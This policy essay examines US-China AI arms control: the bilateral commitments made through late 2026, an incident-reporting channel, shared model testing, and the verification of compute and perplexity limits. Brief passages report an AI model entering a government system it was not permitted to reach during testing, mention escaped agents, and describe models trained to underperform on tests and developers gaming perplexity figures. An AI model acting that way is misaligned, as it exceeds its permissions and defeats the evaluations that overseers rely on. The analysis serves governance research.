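Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the deposit, the shields or the automatic switch today, and they are not sure it should. They find a package of ordinary measures more promising in the near term. American officials could regularly discuss their intentions with Chinese officials. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to use force.

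The last of these would take careful drafting. One earlier bill required the president to consult Congress before fighting expected to last more than a week, which might not cover a strike with AI-designed weapons that was over in hours. The Trump administration also maintained that it did not need approval from Congress to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and Beijing probably remembers that. New rules for AI weapons could even backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire them.

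Patell and Guest doubt any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be. They would probably still fail if Beijing was already sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But the promise only has to last until China catches up or finds some other source of strength.

China would need to trust an American promise more to accept a sharing deal than to refrain from attacking. If it doubts the promise but doesn't attack, its own AI programme still gives it some insurance. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, it would give up much of that insurance and let the United States reach the breakthrough first. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest reconsidering an old alternative, an international monopoly in which a single body controls the most advanced AI, so that no country has to trust whichever one is ahead. But both countries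 would have to give up some sovereignty, as the Baruch Plan would also have required of its members.

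## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and how it could lead to a treaty

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold government talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of these agreements restricts what either country may build or publish. The only evidence for several other commitments is a remark by one American official, or one government's account that the other has not repeated.

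| Commitment | When | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments, in writing |
| A government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September 2026 | Both governments, in writing |
| A communication channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both governments, in writing |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication, not specific to AI | September 2026 | China's foreign ministry |
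| An exchange of methods for testing models before release | November 2026 | Bessent, as something he expects |
| Cooperation to keep AI under human control | November 2026 | China, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| A human role in every major military operation | November 2026 | Bessent, on television |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | November 2026 | Trump, at a press conference |

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

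American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them at a meeting in California. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the American side said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

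In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most precise agreement the two countries have made on AI. It required little of either, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. A president who has only a few minutes to act on a computer's warning has little real control over the decision, but the statement did not cover the software that produces such warnings, and neither country offered the other a way to check compliance.

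Trump and Xi agreed only to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) and Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Some websites have reported instead that they signed an AI safety pact. The summit's broader result was a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which comes first in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

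Arms controllers usually call a situation strategically stable when neither side has a reason to strike first. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on this or any other definition. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that the United States wanted strategic stability but would insist on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Xinhua reports that China's foreign ministry wants stability based on respect, fairness and equality. Negotiators therefore cannot tell from the shared phrase whether an AI treaty should preserve the American lead.

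The new dialogue held its first meeting in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. They met during a round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

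Putting trade negotiators in charge helps because both men can speak for their leaders, which the diplomats in Geneva could not do. But neither runs the agencies that would handle a cyberattack or inspect a laboratory. The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. CBS News reports that in September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily stop too.

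The US and Chinese governments each published an account of the September summit. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a dialogue that would meet again by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the dialogue and the channel in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

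The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, because American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it for systems far beyond human experts. A ban on superintelligence could cover every model on the market under the officials' meaning and none under the researchers' meaning.

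The planned military memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because military officers would learn of an AI accident that looked like an attack before the Treasury did. Defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But progress on the memorandum has been slow, partly because officials in the Trump administration disagree about it, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by The Korea Times.

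### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

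Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second is much weaker, because an army could comply with it and still let drones choose their own targets once the operation had begun.

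Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same problem, asking whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version and includes no specific commitments. VOA reports that neither version of the military agreement appears in any written statement released after the talks.

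A person who approves every strike may still have little control over those decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could write such scenarios together without revealing any technology, and would learn where their ideas of human control differ.

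Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details or date. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he had previously insisted that regulation would help China, and he changed his position while under pressure over technology outages at home. But he still wanted to win, repeating at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted there, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems right, and a non-proliferation treaty would suit that aim better than a cap.

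It isn't clear whether the dialogue met in November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but by 5 December neither government had announced that it took place or published a result. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as the promised exchange. Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident or a method for testing models.

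### Making the incident channel work

The AI channel does not yet have a list of events that each side must report. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such list when they set up their hotline in 1963, but they agreed to report some events in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

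Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, cited by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing haven't agreed on when to notify each other or how to respond. One could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The answers depend on each other, because finance officials could handle a market crash but would be the wrong people to call about an intrusion at a power company.

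A recent case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI said that during internal training and testing in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would not have had to warn Beijing under a channel limited to incidents that cause damage, but it would have if the channel also covered any AI system that gets into the other country's computers without permission.

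The broader rule is probably better. The government giving the warning can't know how the other will interpret an intrusion, and a harmless case lets both governments practise at little risk. But the broader rule would produce more reports, and some would be embarrassing. A government that reports an escaped agent also reveals that one of its laboratories has built an agent able to escape. Early warnings would therefore probably be brief, giving the time, the systems affected and an assurance that nobody ordered the intrusion.

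Even brief warnings would help with later agreements. To send them, each government needs a law requiring its companies to report to it and an office staffed around the clock. Over time each would also learn how reliable the other's warnings are. If three American reports in a row match what Beijing's own investigators find, Beijing has some reason to believe a fourth that it can't check. It would also be useful for Beijing to find out that Washington had kept quiet about a serious case before the two signed a more important agreement.

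### From shared tests to a line in a treaty

To decide which incidents are serious, the two governments need to know how dangerous the models involved are. A non-proliferation treaty needs the same information to define which models companies may not publish or transfer. If both countries accepted the same test, a limit based on what a model can do would track its danger more closely than a limit on compute, because better training methods would soon let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

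American officials could share their test methods while keeping the tests themselves secret. For a hacking task, they could explain how long they let a model work, which tools they give it and how they judge success. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with this kind of limited technical exchange, though he warned that distrust could hold it back.

The two countries could then try a shared method on a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. British and American testers have already examined K3 together, so a Chinese team could run comparable tasks and see whether it gets similar results. If it does, officials on both sides will know that a given score means roughly the same thing in Beijing and Washington. They would still have to take each other's word about models that only their developers can examine. A developer that knows about a test can also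 train a model to do badly on it, so the testers would have to keep writing new tasks.

Suppose both sides agreed that no company may publish a model that completes more than half (an invented figure) of a set of serious hacking tasks. A company would test its model before release, and foreign testers could repeat the test afterwards because the weights would be public. The second test would come too late to stop the release, but it would show whether the company's government had kept its promise. Foreign testers could not run this check on a model that a government secretly gives to an ally.

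### National rules without a treaty

Each government could next require its own companies to protect their weights against theft, test models before release and withhold those above the agreed line. Neither would have to sign anything, and both already have reasons to act. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals use in cyberattacks, and China's security minister has named Mythos as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

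The risk is that one country acts and the other doesn't. Either government could reduce this risk by announcing its rule for a fixed period, say six months, and renewing it only if the other had adopted a similar one.

The superpowers did something like this in 1991. In September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded about a week later with similar cuts. The two sides removed thousands of weapons from service far faster than negotiators could have drafted a treaty. But they arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Parallel promises take effect quickly, but doubts about them tend to grow when relations get worse.

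National rules would also show whether each government can control its own industry. A US president who already had a law against publishing dangerous model weights could make Beijing a credible promise, and a Chinese order to withhold a strong model would reassure Washington.

Parallel rules can differ in important ways, however. China's draft export controls might keep know-how from American competitors while allowing sales to friendly governments. American rules might restrict Chinese access to models while letting American companies supply any ally. Each country could then truthfully claim to control the spread of AI, even though dangerous models would still reach new owners through both. To prevent that, the two governments would have to compare their rules line by line, which is most of the work of drafting a treaty.

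### Trial inspections, limits and an open treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the Americans put off ratifying it because they doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 the two countries let each other's scientists measure one test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. They then agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. The experiment settled their argument about whether measurement was possible by giving both sides the same results, though it didn't make either side trustworthy.

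A trial for AI could start with one data centre in each country, preferably one with older chips. The visitors would try to confirm how many chips it held and whether the owner was using them as stated, while the owner's security staff checked whether the visitors could learn anything they shouldn't. Trump has said he does not want to open American AI to China, so the first site would probably have to run ordinary commercial services.

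Such a trial would also help estimate how long an agreement could last, which in Gan's example depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Nobody knows that cost, because no country has yet inspected a rival's AI data centre under an agreement of this kind. Two or three visits might rule out the most optimistic or pessimistic assumptions, though they would not produce a precise figure.

By this point neither country would have given up much except some secrecy. Rules on publishing and transferring dangerous models could become binding next, and a treaty that covers only non-proliferation could stop there. Limits on the two countries' own development could come later or not at all. In the nuclear case, the first limits on American and Soviet missiles came four years after the NPT opened for signature.

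China is likely to prefer that order. In Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States called in a joint declaration for dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Global Times welcomed the declaration but repeated the usual Chinese view that three-way nuclear arms negotiations would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. Beijing can therefore support non-proliferation while refusing limits on its own arsenal. If it reasons the same way about AI, it will reject a cap while it is behind, but may still agree to keep dangerous models from others.

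The United States and China could then offer other governments a common draft, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Geneva in 1967. The earlier work would make joining more attractive. Few governments can test a frontier model thoroughly by themselves, and most would benefit from incident warnings, so the two countries could provide testing and warnings to members in return for a promise not to acquire or pass on dangerous models.

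### Four plans with different destinations

Researchers' plans share some early steps but aim at different agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most demanding. Its members would phase in the rules under a governing council. The treaty would cap training runs by the number of calculations rather than by what models can do, so finding and monitoring AI chips would contribute much more to it than shared tests of models' abilities, which would contribute little.

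Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts just over half that long even when monitoring costs half as much. The pause would probably need still cheaper monitoring or a halt to the growth of computing power. Under either plan, trial inspections would have to come early.

The Carnegie Endowment's "AI safety in parallel" proposes much less. Both governments would make AI safer under their own laws, without a common treaty. This fits the politics of 2026 better than the other plans do, because Trump could present every rule as an American decision. Its weakness is that either government could drop its rules without breaking a promise to the other.

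The proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue come closest to offering a path to non-proliferation in the strict sense. Chan's shared rules against misuse could come first, followed by Jiang's hotline and Sisson's limits on AI-initiated attacks. Zheng proposes eventually bringing in other countries. The rules would have little effect unless they also covered open weights.

A government can define an incident or compare test methods before it chooses among these plans, but the choice is more urgent for chips. Scher and colleagues expect the supply chain to loosen over time, so a country that spends five years on parallel safety rules may no longer be able to locate enough of the world's chips to enforce a cap. If Washington and Beijing want a cap to remain possible, they need to start recording where large numbers of chips go well before either is ready to accept a limit. The NPT is not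 a useful model for this, because it did not depend on counting the superpowers' own weapons.

### Whether small agreements lead to large ones

Lonergan, who describes the 2026 measures in War on the Rocks as confidence-building rather than arms control, warns that talks can become an end in themselves. The meetings held under a 1998 US-China agreement on military safety at sea are a good example. Officers from the two countries have met ever since, with interruptions, including in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. The meetings may well have prevented accidents, but in 28 years they have not led to any limit on either navy. China also suspended them in 2022, when they were most needed, over an American politician's visit to Taiwan.

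Beijing may even prefer talks without results. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says China's goal in the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The article reports that Beijing promised an action plan for the relationship but gave no details or timeline. But the talks do not appear to have made the United States complacent. Its new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

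Cyber diplomacy is a worse precedent. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also set up regular talks and a hotline. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The talks had not produced a shared way to decide who was behind an attack, so each new accusation ended in a denial, much as happened after the break-ins at American agencies in December 2026.

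Other confidence-building measures did lead to stronger agreements. Thirty-five countries from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to announce large military exercises in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, they agreed to give notice earlier, to include smaller exercises and, for the first time, to allow inspections that the host could not refuse. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. Three months before signing it, they had agreed to set up risk reduction centres, which they then used to send the notifications the treaty required.

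The countries in Stockholm accepted inspections that made the next agreement easier to verify, and the missile treaty later used the risk reduction centres. Officers at the maritime talks, by contrast, discussed behaviour but built nothing that a later limit would need. Gorbachev also wanted arms control far more than his predecessors had, so the earlier measures don't fully explain the later agreements. By this standard, an incident channel could prepare for a treaty if it came with a reporting law and a tested set of definitions, but not if it consisted only of a telephone number and an annual meeting.

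The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, advises Washington to talk to Beijing without signing anything. It cites two past treaties as warnings. In the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, five naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, so they competed in cruisers instead. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. The Soviet Union secretly broke the other treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention.

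The naval treaty shows the need for careful drafting more than it shows that states shouldn't sign. It stopped an expensive race to build battleships for more than a decade, and Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving, so the other members had some warning. But countries responded to the limits on battleships by building cruisers, and a similar shift would be a serious problem for a cap on AI development. If governments limit the size of training runs, companies will look for better training methods or use the computing power to run models for longer. A ban on publishing weights is harder to get around in this way, because a company that sells access to its model instead is doing what the treaty intends.

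The biological weapons case supports R Street more strongly, because it shows the danger of relying on a promise that nobody can check. But refusing to sign does not remove that danger. The human-control agreement in Shenzhen is unsigned, and nobody can check whether either side is keeping it. Its wording is also so loose that each government can decide for itself what it has promised. Washington could have used a signed agreement to settle the wording, and it gets little protection from leaving this one unsigned.

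Talks can also be useful without leading to a treaty. Former American officials told Chow that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China gains the same kind of insight into the United States, and the side that is ahead usually has more to hide. Exchanging information about safety incidents and test methods still seems worthwhile for the United States, because Chinese officials can read more about American laboratories than American officials know about Chinese ones.

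R Street's advice is sound for limits on development, because neither country can yet verify them. It is less convincing for a rule on open weights, because any violation would be public. The United States would risk little by agreeing to such a rule if it kept the right to leave if China broke it. The case for agreeing to a ban on secret transfers to allies is weaker.

The slow pace of negotiations is a bigger obstacle than a lack of useful steps. The two governments took four months to hold a dialogue after agreeing to one, and more than two months later they had not published a definition of an incident. Getting from Helsinki to the missile treaty took 12 years. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so thousands of private actors would have the abilities that worry officials today long before a treaty negotiated at that pace came into force. Washington and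 Beijing would therefore have to work on several steps at once. National rules on publishing weights are the most urgent because a release cannot be undone, and governments can adopt them before they have a better hotline or a trial inspection.

Even Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi will have another chance to prepare for one in December 2026, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed on a list of incidents that each country must report and named two offices to receive the reports, the results would be modest, but negotiators could use them in a later treaty.

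## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Inspectors with full access to a data centre could show whether its owner was obeying a treaty, but they could also steal its models, read its customers' data and learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### The trade-off between proof and security

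When two rivals arm against each other, both pay for weapons that largely cancel out, so both could gain by stopping. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, their model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The rival would spot cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off.

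But inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In a hypothetical case, Washington will sign only if it has a 60% chance of catching a Chinese violation, but inspections that give it more than a 50% chance would expose too much of China's defences, so no level of inspection is acceptable to both states. They could still agree if a new method gave Washington a 60% chance while revealing less, or if American satellites could provide the same chance without inspections.

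The evidence comes from three arms races. In the 1920s the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could easily see it. They never limited aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had in stock. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

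The United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles in 1972, once satellites could count the silos. Intermediate-range missiles were on mobile launchers, so a ban on them needed inspections. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded the right to visit any missile site at any time, then concluded that they could not give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

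Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Washington took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to know, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and Washington wanted Saddam gone anyway. But the case shows that a state can have good reason to keep inspectors out even when it is hiding no weapons.

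### Data centres with many kinds of user

A large data centre is easy to spot, but the work inside it is hard to classify. The same chips can run a shop's customer service in the morning and analyse satellite pictures for an army in the afternoon. A cloud company may rent them to businesses, universities and the military at the same time. An inspector looking for a banned training run would have to examine machines that hold a developer's model weights, a hospital's records or a defence ministry's plans. If the owner closed off part of the building, the inspector could not tell whether this was to hide a violation or to honour a military contract.

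The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ask countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. Sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, would get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it at these sites because fewer foreigners would visit them.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. It gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but left the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb unmonitored. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that imperfect monitoring can be enough and that Iran would never have accepted more. The compromise is riskier for AI, because a military data centre could carry out a banned training run from start to finish, while explosives tests are no use to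 a country without nuclear material.

An independent inspectorate could protect secrets by telling each government only whether the other had complied. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that could do this, but their draft requires it to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. Both would probably insist on that, because neither would trust a verdict it could not check. But then any secrets the inspectorate learned would reach the government most interested in them.

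Washington would also want more access than Beijing to be equally confident of compliance, because Beijing can learn a great deal about American data centres from journalists and investors, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when the United States pressed for inspections and the more closed Soviet Union resisted them.

### From declared chips to hidden sites

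*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a government has to prove: that its data centres did the work it declared, that this work was allowed, that they did no other large-scale work, and that it has no other large data centres. A government that wants to cheat will target whichever claim inspectors check least well, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can easily hide another one.

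Under the MIRI draft, each country would begin by declaring, within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration would list locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. The country would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips do. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

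Inspectors would then compare the list with sales records. This is easier for chips than for most goods, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print them. The comparison could still miss smuggled chips and chips that China makes itself, which foreign sales records do not cover. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The count has to be very accurate, because if a country had a million chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run in about three days.

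Inspectors would then visit the sites to count the chips, seal equipment and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear plants, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In nuclear arms control, the host country's officials stay with the inspectors throughout, which limits what the inspectors can see or take.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of undeclared sites in each country. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. An owner could hardly remove thousands of chips in that time, but it could erase the records of how they had been used. A more serious weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the governing council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so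 either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, the council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority.

The hardest step is confirming what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers they trust and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the developer had falsified 2% of the stretches, checking 100 of them would expose at least one fake about 87% of the time. However, developers might learn to fabricate records that pass this test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect these fakes.

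Rerunning the work shows that the declared training took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could measure the chips' power draw and compare it with what the declared work should need. They could also attach devices to the cables between the chips to sample the traffic. Power meters are less intrusive than these devices but easily miss small violations. A data centre with 100,000 chips performs about 10^26 operations in a month, so a secret run of 10^24 would be 1% of its work.

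Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis in a small computer centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply and secure the computers. The host would control the building around them, block outside connections and search people as they left. The developer's model and data could go in, but only a short answer, such as whether the run complied, could come out. Engineers from both countries would vet the monitoring devices in advance and take random samples apart to look for spying equipment. Like the sensor at the missile factory, these arrangements would let inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets.

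Finally, each country would look for sites the other had hidden. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so satellites can usually find a site with more than 10,000 of them by its size, heat and power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy power use could disguise a data centre. A site with 1,000 chips needs less than a megawatt before cooling, no more than many ordinary factories. Finding it would depend mainly on sales records, spies and informants. Scher and colleagues propose offering the informants asylum. Nobody knows how well relying on informants would work, because that depends on how many people have to share the secret and how loyal they are.

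### How long a compute limit stays useful

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. Anyone could do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23, since their owners could otherwise keep improving them.

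A cluster of 1,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of an H100), would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. This assumes that the chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they would perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second, and dividing 10^24 by this gives 2.5 million seconds. Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days for the same number of chips by assuming 50% use and a less precise number format that doubles the speed. A treaty would have to define how to count operations in that format, as their draft does.

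Inspectors would therefore have roughly 12 to 29 days to find a hidden site of this size, which satellites might well miss. They might succeed, but better algorithms would soon make the task much harder. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to the 1,000 chips.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run at signing | Time with 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
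|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 29 days | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 hours | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 12 |

After four years, a developer could match the original limit with 12 chips, fewer than the draft would require anyone to declare. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. The historical rate may also be too low now, because it comes from a time when AI did little AI research.

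The parties could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research instead, which is even harder to check. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last, and think verification should cover the most advanced AI long enough for people to understand it and prepare defences before it spreads. According to Gan, Baker's earlier study of nuclear verification similarly stresses detecting violations quickly and updating the rules as technology changes.

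The MIRI limit is also low for the available verification tools. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times the limit. A higher limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would permit models that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous to build.

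### Limiting something other than compute

A treaty could limit the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so allowing only slow cables would still let a company serve its customers. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anything on the chips. But developers are looking for ways to train over slow connections, and the rule would become useless if they succeeded.

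The parties could also limit how capable a finished model is. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

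Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p is the probability it assigned to the actual next word, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the passage. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

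A limit on perplexity would not go out of date in the way the table describes, because better algorithms lower a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. Inspectors could also test a model on secret passages of text in a guarded computer centre and release only a single number. But they could test only the models that developers gave them, so they would still have to search for hidden chips.

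Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers can easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

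The objections to using perplexity as a measure of capability are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also make a model look weaker with a very simple change to its output. If the model gives the right word a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.25, the developer could alter the output to show 40% and spread the rest thinly over other words. The model would still choose the right word, but its perplexity would double to 2.5. Inspectors could correct for this trick, but a determined developer would find subtler ones.

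Perplexity may suit a voluntary agreement between laboratories better than a treaty, because companies that want to share information have less reason to manipulate the figure than a government trying to evade a treaty. In a treaty, it could supplement a compute limit by helping inspectors detect improvements in algorithms. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would still be needed to determine whether a particular model was safe to release.

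### Why copied weights are harder to trace

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the resulting model can be copied in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 25 gigabits a second can send it in just over five minutes. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but inspectors can't detect a copied model this way because copying leaves the original in place.

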